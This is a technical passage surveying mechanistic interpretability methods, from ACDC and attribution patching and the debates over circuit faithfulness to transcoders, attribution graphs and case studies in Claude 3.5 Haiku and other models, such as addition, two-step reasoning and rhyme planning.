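Finding the indirect-object circuit took a long series of patching experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated patching of this kind with an algorithm called ACDC, described in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). A person still has to choose the behaviour, the pairs of prompts and the kind of component to use as nodes, and interpret what the algorithm finds.

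ACDC compares the predictions of the whole model with those of a smaller and smaller subgraph. Its measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start with the whole graph, and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace the signal along it with the signal from the second prompt.
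3. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and the divergence is currently 0.10. If cutting one edge raises the divergence to 0.12, ACDC deletes the edge. If cutting the next edge then raises it to 0.31, ACDC keeps that one. Each decision depends on the earlier deletions, so when two edges can substitute for each other, ACDC deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other.

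Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on the Greater-Than circuit, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand in GPT-2 small. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the model gives higher probability to two-digit endings above 17. The second prompts use a year ending in 01, which rules out almost no endings. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, that the earlier work had identified all 68, and that these included all five types of component in the circuit. The manual circuit, as they encoded it, has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of them.

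The algorithm was less reliable on other tasks. Its results depended heavily on the threshold and the measure, and it tended to miss components that lower the correct answer's score. In the indirect-object task, it found the negative name movers only at very low thresholds, where it also included many heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported.

Circuits found by hand are also an imperfect standard. Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed a circuit in a four-layer model that completes descriptions of Python functions, but they had no software for testing individual edges. When Conmy and colleagues tested the circuit's 37 edges, the logit difference was −1.6, meaning that on average a wrong answer got a higher logit than the right one. The logit difference was 0.48 for the whole model, which has 1,377 edges, and 0.32 for a 98-edge circuit found by ACDC.

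### Attribution patching

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which gives the slope of the output measure with respect to each activation. For each activation,

estimated effect = (value on second prompt − value on first prompt) × slope

For a component with many activations, the method adds these products together. It needs one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, however many components the model has. Like the adjoint network, it calculates backwards from a single output.

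The estimate is linear, so it can be inaccurate when the change is large. The neuron with weights 2 and −4 outputs 2 when its inputs are 3 and 1, and its slope with respect to the first input is 2. If the first input is 1 on the second prompt, attribution patching estimates a change of (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, but the output falls by only 2 because the ReLU stops it at zero.

A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. In this example, the slope is 2 while the first input falls from 3 to 2, and 0 while it falls from 2 to 1. The average is 1, which gives the correct change of −2. EAP-IG needs several backward passes rather than one.

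### Small changes to the test

Wang and colleagues' 87% became the best-known faithfulness score in the field. Miller and colleagues showed how much the score depended on the test. They listed six choices researchers make in ablating a circuit, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what values to substitute, and whether to treat token positions separately. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination.

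Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes, although their hypothesis specified edges. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the specified positions, the median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the whole model's did. Ablating at every position and using values from single prompts instead of averages each lowered the scores. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit's output favored the wrong name.

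The score also depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, both average 2.5, which gives a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and calculating the percentages first gave substantially higher scores. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while differing greatly from it on many prompts.

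Miller and colleagues argue that some of these choices change which circuit is correct. They used Tracr, a program that compiles known algorithms into small transformers. In one of these transformers, an edge carries information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt. Replacing the edge's signal with the signal from another prompt does no harm, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) destroys the position information, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under the second test. Conmy and colleagues had searched for circuits by swapping in signals from other prompts but had checked the results against the edges needed under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the check, ACDC and two rival methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

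For the indirect-object task, zero ablation would require the circuit to include the components that lead the model to predict a name. Mean ablation preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice between names. The 87% score is valid for that narrower task, but it isn't comparable to a score from a different kind of ablation.

### Statistical tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned claims about circuits into three strict statistical tests:

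- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse. They allowed either to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the original model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path, which presumably does nothing.

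| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python descriptions | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that passed at least one test came from very small models or from Tracr. The two GPT-2 small circuits, for indirect-object identification and Greater-Than, failed every test. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and about 50% from the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

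A circuit can fail the equivalence test even if it performs almost as well as the model, because the test counts how often each outscores the other and ignores the margin. A circuit that scored 1% below the model on every prompt would fail. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data are too weak to show a difference, so a pass can be misleading. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

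Shi and colleagues also found that the indirect-object and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But when they substituted activations from a second prompt, removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This did not happen under zero ablation. They concluded that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

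### Evaluation since 2025

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, gave researchers a common set of tasks and a public leaderboard. It measures a method's faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and combines the results into one score, so researchers can't improve a method's ranking by reporting only its best size. In the first results, attribution methods and methods that learn which components to mask did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition using the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well.

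Using a common score doesn't solve the problem that Miller and colleagues described. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that in models with at least 410 million parameters, setting every edge outside the circuit to zero reduced accuracy to 0.5% or less. Accuracy was 35–90% in a more lenient version that kept all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits. It ran ACDC, attribution patching and two other methods 30 times on each task, then compared circuits of the same size from the same method. Faithfulness sometimes favoured the worse circuit, and the type of intervention affected how often this happened and how much worse the chosen circuit was. Selecting by faithfulness can therefore discard a good circuit that the search has found.

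Researchers have responded with several checks. *CircuitKIT* includes six, among them whether a search finds the same circuit on different samples of data and whether the circuit survives different ways of corrupting the prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a circuit for each prompt and uses the agreement among them to define the circuit for the task. The framework of Barez and colleagues separates three questions: whether attribution scores match causal effects, how much of the behaviour the circuit covers, and whether people can use the explanation.

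*MechRL* (2026) checks whether removing a circuit destroys the behaviour, whether a random subgraph of the same size does worse, and whether the circuit contains the components that earlier researchers reported. Any mistakes in the published circuits carry over into the last check. That check is even less suitable for testing language models that act as interpretability researchers, because the published circuits may be in their training data. When *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) asked GPT-5 about the indirect-object circuit, the model described the name movers and S-inhibition heads from memory, though it wrongly credited the work to Anthropic.

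Researchers now use these methods on models much larger than GPT-2 small. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models of up to 27 billion parameters as they graded text, and removed each circuit's edges one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Accuracy usually held steady at first and then collapsed. On one task, it often dropped after the removal of a single edge.

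## Circuit tracing with attribution graphs, 2025

The circuits that researchers found by intervention usually had whole attention heads as nodes and left the MLP layers unexplained. A circuit made of features has to pass through those layers, where one feature affects the next through thousands of neurons, each nonlinear and often with several meanings. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by training a second network to replace the MLP layers, then tracing circuits through the replacement. Two groups had worked out the main steps in 2024.

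### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, objected that patching describes only one input at a time. Patching may show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to. They wanted to read the strength of connections from the weights, as Olah and colleagues had done in InceptionV1.

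They used a transcoder, a trained substitute that takes in what an MLP layer takes in and tries to reproduce what the layer puts out. (A sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input, so it can show what a layer represents but not how the layer computes it.) A transcoder has many more neurons than the layer it replaces, and training keeps most of them at zero on any one input. These neurons are its features. If x is the vector that the MLP layer reads, feature i has the activation

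zᵢ = ReLU(encᵢ · x + bᵢ)

and the transcoder's output is

TC(x) = Σ zᵢ decᵢ + b

The encoder vector encᵢ determines what the feature responds to, and the decoder vector decᵢ determines what it adds to the residual stream. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and bᵢ and b are learned constants. Training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the copy, and the second penalises activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse copy.

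A transcoder still has a ReLU for every feature, so it has not removed the nonlinearity. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, who developed the same approach, explain why it helps anyway. The nonlinearity now sits inside a node that a person can hope to interpret, and the links between nodes are plain multiplication. Feature i contributes

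zᵢ (decᵢ · encⱼ)

to the total of feature j in a later layer at the same token. The activation zᵢ depends on the prompt. The second factor is a virtual weight, which is the same for every prompt.

Researchers can sometimes work out what a feature does from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one early feature in GPT-2 small by the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all pieces of European surnames, most of them Polish. They also examined 50 random transcoder features and 50 sparse-autoencoder features without knowing which was which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The transcoder features were therefore no harder to interpret, at least for the researchers who had built the transcoder.

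A single contribution to a feature's activation can be larger than the total because other contributions can be negative. Ge and colleagues studied a feature in GPT-2 small that is active inside square brackets. At the 3 in text like "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for opening brackets contributed 314% of the studied feature's activation. Negative contributions, mainly from a feature for closing brackets, brought the total to 100%.

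### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues changed the design so that a feature can write to every later layer as well as its own. In this cross-layer transcoder, a feature in layer k reads the stream once,

aᵢ = JumpReLU(encᵢ · xₖ)

where xₖ is the stream at that layer, and JumpReLU sets anything below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values alone. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ is

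ŷ_ℓ = Σ aᵢ decᵢ→ℓ, summed over all features i in layers 1 to ℓ

where decᵢ→ℓ is the vector that feature i writes at layer ℓ. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖decᵢ‖ aᵢ)

where y_ℓ is the real output, ‖decᵢ‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together, and the researchers choose λ and c. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. A very active feature therefore costs hardly more than a fairly active one, and the penalty mostly limits how many features are active.

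Cross-layer transcoders replaced per-layer ones because models tend to repeat the same features from layer to layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. In graphs of a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders to 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

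Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may be wrong. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph cannot show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the original model might work that way, in which case the graph misdescribes it.

They trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

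| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP layer's output replaced by the transcoder's. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence, so this figure excludes the easiest tokens and the original's mistakes. Each layer's errors change the next layer's input, so they can build up.

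The replacement model gives a different answer from the original model half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. The researchers build a more exact one for each prompt, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights, the scale factors that normalise the residual stream, and the difference between each MLP output and the transcoder's version of it. Then they hold the attention weights and scale factors fixed and add the differences back as constants.

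The local replacement model has exactly the same outputs as the original model on the prompt it was built for. Its construction guarantees this, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Even a transcoder that produced only zeros would give the same match, because the added constants would supply the entire MLP output. If someone changes an activation, the two models' outputs can differ, because the original recomputes values that the local model holds fixed.

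### Edges

An attribution graph is a picture of the local replacement model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate output tokens and the error nodes, which stand for the added constants. A feature that is active at three token positions gives three nodes. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between them. In full,

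w(s→t) = Σ decₛ→ℓ J_ℓ encₜ, summed over the layers ℓ from that of s up to the one before t

The matrix J_ℓ combines every path that a vector written at layer ℓ can take to t without passing through an MLP layer. The residual stream carries the vector unchanged, and an attention head multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and the head's OV matrix.

Suppose s is a feature at the word "Dallas" with an activation of 4, and t is a feature at the last word of the prompt. Only attention heads can carry information between positions. One head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.9, and its OV matrix connects the output of s to the input of t with a strength of 0.5. A second head gives "Dallas" an attention weight of 0.2, and its OV matrix connects them with a strength of −0.5. The virtual weight is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.35. Multiplying it by the activation of s gives the edge from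 s to t a weight of 4 × 0.35 = 1.4.

Edges into the same node add up exactly to its pre-activation. If t also receives 2.0 from a feature at "capital" and −0.4 from an error node, and nothing else, its pre-activation is 1.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 3.0. If this is above the threshold, the activation is also 3.0. The sum is exact because nothing between the nodes is nonlinear once the attention weights and scale factors are fixed, whereas attribution patching only estimates an effect from a slope. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows which information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

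As with the adjoint network, one backward calculation from a target gives the edges from all its sources. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges.

### Influence and pruning

Nobody can read a graph of that size, so Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output and drop the low scorers. They replace every edge with its absolute value and divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these numbers, with a row for each target and a column for each source, then A² holds the strengths of all the two-step paths, A³ those of the three-step paths, and so on. The total is

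B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Mason used the same kind of series for a loop, with a single gain in place of the matrix. An attribution graph has no loops, so the series stops by itself.

Take a graph with one token e, two features f1 and f2, and an output t. Its edges are e→f1 = 3, e→f2 = 1, f1→f2 = 1, f1→t = 3 and f2→t = −1. All of f1's input comes from e. Half of f2's comes from e and half from f1. Three quarters of t's comes from f1 and one quarter from f2, ignoring the sign. The matrix A is

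| Target | from e | from f1 | from f2 | from t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

The last row of B gives the influences on t. For f2 it is just the direct 0.25. For f1 it is 0.75 directly plus 0.5 × 0.25 through f2, or 0.875. For e it is 1, since everything in this graph starts from the token. Three paths from e make up that 1, and the last column gives what each really contributes to t:

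| Path | Influence | Contribution to t |
|---|---|---|
| e → f1 → t | 0.75 | +3 |
| e → f2 → t | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| e → f1 → f2 → t | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | +2 |

The contributions partly cancel, but the influences add up because they use absolute values. This hides that f2 suppresses t, which would rise from 2 to 3 without f2. Pruning would also remove f2 before f1, because f2 has the lower score, and a reader of the pruned graph would see nothing suppressing t.

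By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They chose the thresholds by hand. To see how much goes missing, they use a completeness score, the share of the nodes' input that comes from tokens and features rather than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors too. For one prompt about an acronym, they report:

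| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The replacement score, a stricter measure, is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. In the small graph it is 1. If an error node supplied a quarter of f1's input, it would have an influence of 0.25 × 0.875 = 0.22, and the replacement score would fall to 0.78. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37. Their completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. An explanation can account for most of each node's input but trace less of the output's influence back to the prompt, because the unexplained portions accumulate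 over successive steps.

### Grouping features and testing the graph

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, and many of them do the same job. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". Three features active at "Digital" respond to that word in different contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. The researchers merge such nodes into a "supernode". In the simplified graph, each of the last three words of the name activates features for outputting its first letter in the right place, and these features lead to "DAG".

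Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed, so they grouped by hand. Two people could reasonably draw different diagrams from one graph. In the companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

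The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a supernode's activations in the original model, often to the negative of their usual values, and check whether later supernodes and the output respond as the graph predicts. In the acronym case, suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" supernode weakened the features for saying "DA".

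The method guarantees part of such a result. Suppose the graph has edges from A to B and from B to C, and the researchers suppress A. They apply this change over a range of layers, hold the MLP outputs in that range at precomputed values, and keep the attention weights fixed. If the range ends at B's layer, B has to weaken, because the experiment uses the same vectors that gave the edge from A to B. The real tests are whether C also weakens and whether the output changes.

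Ameisen and colleagues made two other choices that make success more likely. They tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect on the output. They also had to change features by large amounts. Setting the single feature for saying "A" in the second place to −1 times its usual activation had only a minor effect, so they used −5. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so an intervention has to make up for the rest. But setting a feature to −5 times its usual activation puts the model in a state it may never reach on its own, which was also the objection to setting parts to zero.

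The more systematic tests don't depend on a well-chosen example. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured how much each later feature changed. They compared the size of each change with the ablated feature's influence on the later feature in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical. Because influence has no sign, they ignored the sign of the changes, so f2 in the small graph would pass this test whether it raised or lowered t.

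They also made the same change to an earlier feature in the local replacement model and in the original, and compared the effects on the stream. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 37 degrees apart, and their squared difference is 0.4 times their squared length.

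The agreement worsened with each further layer, so a chain of two edges deserves more trust than a chain of ten. The size of the response was much less accurate than its direction, perhaps because the original model rescales its stream after a change and the local model does not. Larger transcoders copied the model's activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so copying the activations well is evidently not enough to copy the mechanism well.

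### 36 + 59

The researchers could check their labels best on addition, where they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, and its graph combines several routes. On one route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On another, features for last digits of 6 and 9 lead to a feature for that pair of digits, and then to one for sums that end in 5. A third route has intermediate precision. Neither of the first two gives the answer alone, but together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

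The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the calculation needs such a step. Suppose a single feature tried to detect a sum of 5 directly from the two numbers. Its pre-activation is g(first number) + h(second number) for some functions g and h, so

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are above its threshold. At least one bracket on the right must then be above the threshold too. The feature is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it does not respond only to sums of 5.

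When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the last-digit route weakened, the approximate route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. That is the correct tens digit followed by the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By this explanation, suppressing the 9 should leave 6 + 6 and give 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution about this kind of numerology. Both results support the idea of separate routes, since the tens digit stayed correct each time, but the explanation matched the last digit in only one of the two cases.

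A result from another context is more convincing because the intervention specified which last digit should come out. Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. For this journal, the year is the volume number plus 1959, so the model again has to add numbers ending in 6 and 9. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

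When the model was asked how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a different process from the one by which it learns to add.

The researchers had at first mislabelled the 6-and-9 feature, from examples of text alone, as a feature for sums that end in 5. They noticed the mistake only when they saw the plots of all 10,000 sums. Most features have no such plot, so similar mistakes are harder to catch.

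### A wiring diagram for one prompt

Lindsey and colleagues compare the mapping of features and their connections to a neuroscientist's "wiring diagram" of the brain. But such a diagram, or connectome, stays the same whatever the animal is doing, while every edge of an attribution graph depends on the activations and attention weights from one prompt. The virtual weights between transcoder features are closer to a connectome, and Ameisen and colleagues call them one.

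These weights were hard to interpret. Millions of features share the stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight between them. In the 18-layer model, a feature for saying the name of a game had many of its strongest connections to features with no clear relation to games. Giving more weight to pairs that are active together removed many irrelevant connections, but it also discards useful ones, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time. The researchers had more success when they kept only features active on sums. Most of the connections then made sense, and together they formed a more general version of the 36 + 59 circuit.

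### Dallas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found the share hard to measure. They chose their published cases from these successes. They describe the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist and make no claim about how common those mechanisms are.

One attribution graph covers a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might reach the answer "Austin" through two steps of reasoning, or it might have memorised it from a similar sentence. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also raise the score for "Austin" directly. Dallas, Texas and Austin therefore form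 a feedforward loop, the motif that Milo and colleagues had counted in bacteria and chips.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for saying a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The swap that produced "Sacramento" is the strongest evidence for the middle step. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a second prompt, which asked about Oakland. If the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, this swap should not have made it answer "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some needed larger activations, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit. None of these experiments measures how much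 the model normally relies on the step through Texas and how much on the shortcut.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku can select possible rhymes before it writes the second line of a couplet. They had expected it to start the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced the word "rabbit" back through the attribution graph to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

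Interventions at the line break changed the ending. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem at the line break, "green" became a likely ending. The same intervention at other tokens had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" produced a line with that ending 70% of the time.

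The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped activate features for comparisons, which led to the word "like" in the middle of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" changed "like" to a word that suited "habit". This is stronger evidence of planning than being able to predict a later word from the model's activations, which might be possible even if the model never used that information.

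Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words, and their evidence does not show which.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a free library for making attribution graphs of models whose weights are public, so other researchers could look for the same thing in other models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that reads images as well as text. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted it to a model that generates images by removing noise in steps. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step rather than a whole picture.

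In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a later word and to prepare for that word. For example, to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", the model must first choose "an". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a".

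The graphs contained features for "accountant" before the model had written the article. Setting such features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all the other features fixed, so the plan seems to work largely through intermediate features for saying "a" or "an".

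Rhymes gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets, and the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. These models often had features for the rhyme in advance, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that a planned word shaped the rest of the line as "rabbit" had in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they pushed the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, some planning of this kind did appear, and it increased with model size.

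## What attribution graphs leave out, and attempts to supply it

In May 2025, Anthropic released a library for making attribution graphs, along with an interface on Neuronpedia, a public website where anyone can make a graph for a prompt. EleutherAI, a research group, wrote a second library, and the company Goodfire built its own version. Later that year, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared results from these groups and Google DeepMind in a joint report. By then, visitors to Neuronpedia had made more than 7,000 graphs.

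The replications supported many of the original findings. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) activated Texas features and then features for saying "Austin", and it also used a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin", as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. In a 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, features for the ends of clauses helped determine how the model read ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence. The graphs also contained parts nobody could interpret, and they had gaps, several of which come from the method itself.

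### Why a head attended where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, which shows that attention heads copied the name but doesn't show why they attended to it.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap by splitting up the score xᵢ M xⱼᵀ, which determines how much position i attends to position j. If the stream at each position is a sum of features, the score becomes

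score = Σ aₚ a_q (vₚ M v_qᵀ) + terms for a constant and an error

summed over every pair of a feature p at position i and a feature q at position j. Here aₚ and a_q are the features' activations, and vₚ and v_q are their directions. Suppose position i has one feature, with an activation of 2, and position j has two, with activations of 3 and 1. If M connects the first pair with a strength of 0.5 and the second with a strength of −1, the pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 1 × (−1) = −2, and the score is 1.

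Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which attention heads carried each edge. The number of routes through heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that no edge passes through a chain of heads. But edges through an MLP layer, which were linear with transcoders, are now nonlinear and may hold only for very similar prompts.

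In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied the name responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only from the calculation of these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. A second set of heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

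This resembles the induction circuit in the two-layer model of 2021, but here the heads match categories of words as well as particular tokens. The account is still incomplete because it leaves out position. If a text mentions several aunts, the features described so far don't explain how the model picks the most recent one. The intervention also had to cover 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers froze the attention of the other heads, so some heads probably compensate for others, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

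In another case, the original kind of graph would have missed the main step. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they clashed. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. The features at "banana" differed little between the two prompts in any way that would explain the answers, but different heads carried the information onwards.

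When the researchers replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' attention scores, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took larger interventions. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", again with no clear sign that the model first calculated the sum.

A high score doesn't guarantee much attention, because the softmax compares each score with the scores at other positions. With four positions, a score of 3 gets nearly all the attention if the other three are −2, but only a quarter if they are also 3. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the low scores that mattered.

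Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measure the attention weight itself, after the softmax. Their method, ACC++, needs no transcoders and no second prompt. It relies on a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts (the singular value decomposition),

M = Σ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

where each part pairs a direction uₖ at the attending position with a direction vₖ at the attended one, and σₖ is the strength of the pairing. The method then works as follows:

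1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends.
2. Split the stream at one of the positions into the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers, plus the token's own vector.
3. Split each output into its parts along the head's directions. Each part is a candidate "signal".
4. Remove the signals with the largest estimated effect, one at a time, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges.
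5. Do the same for the other position, and then for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

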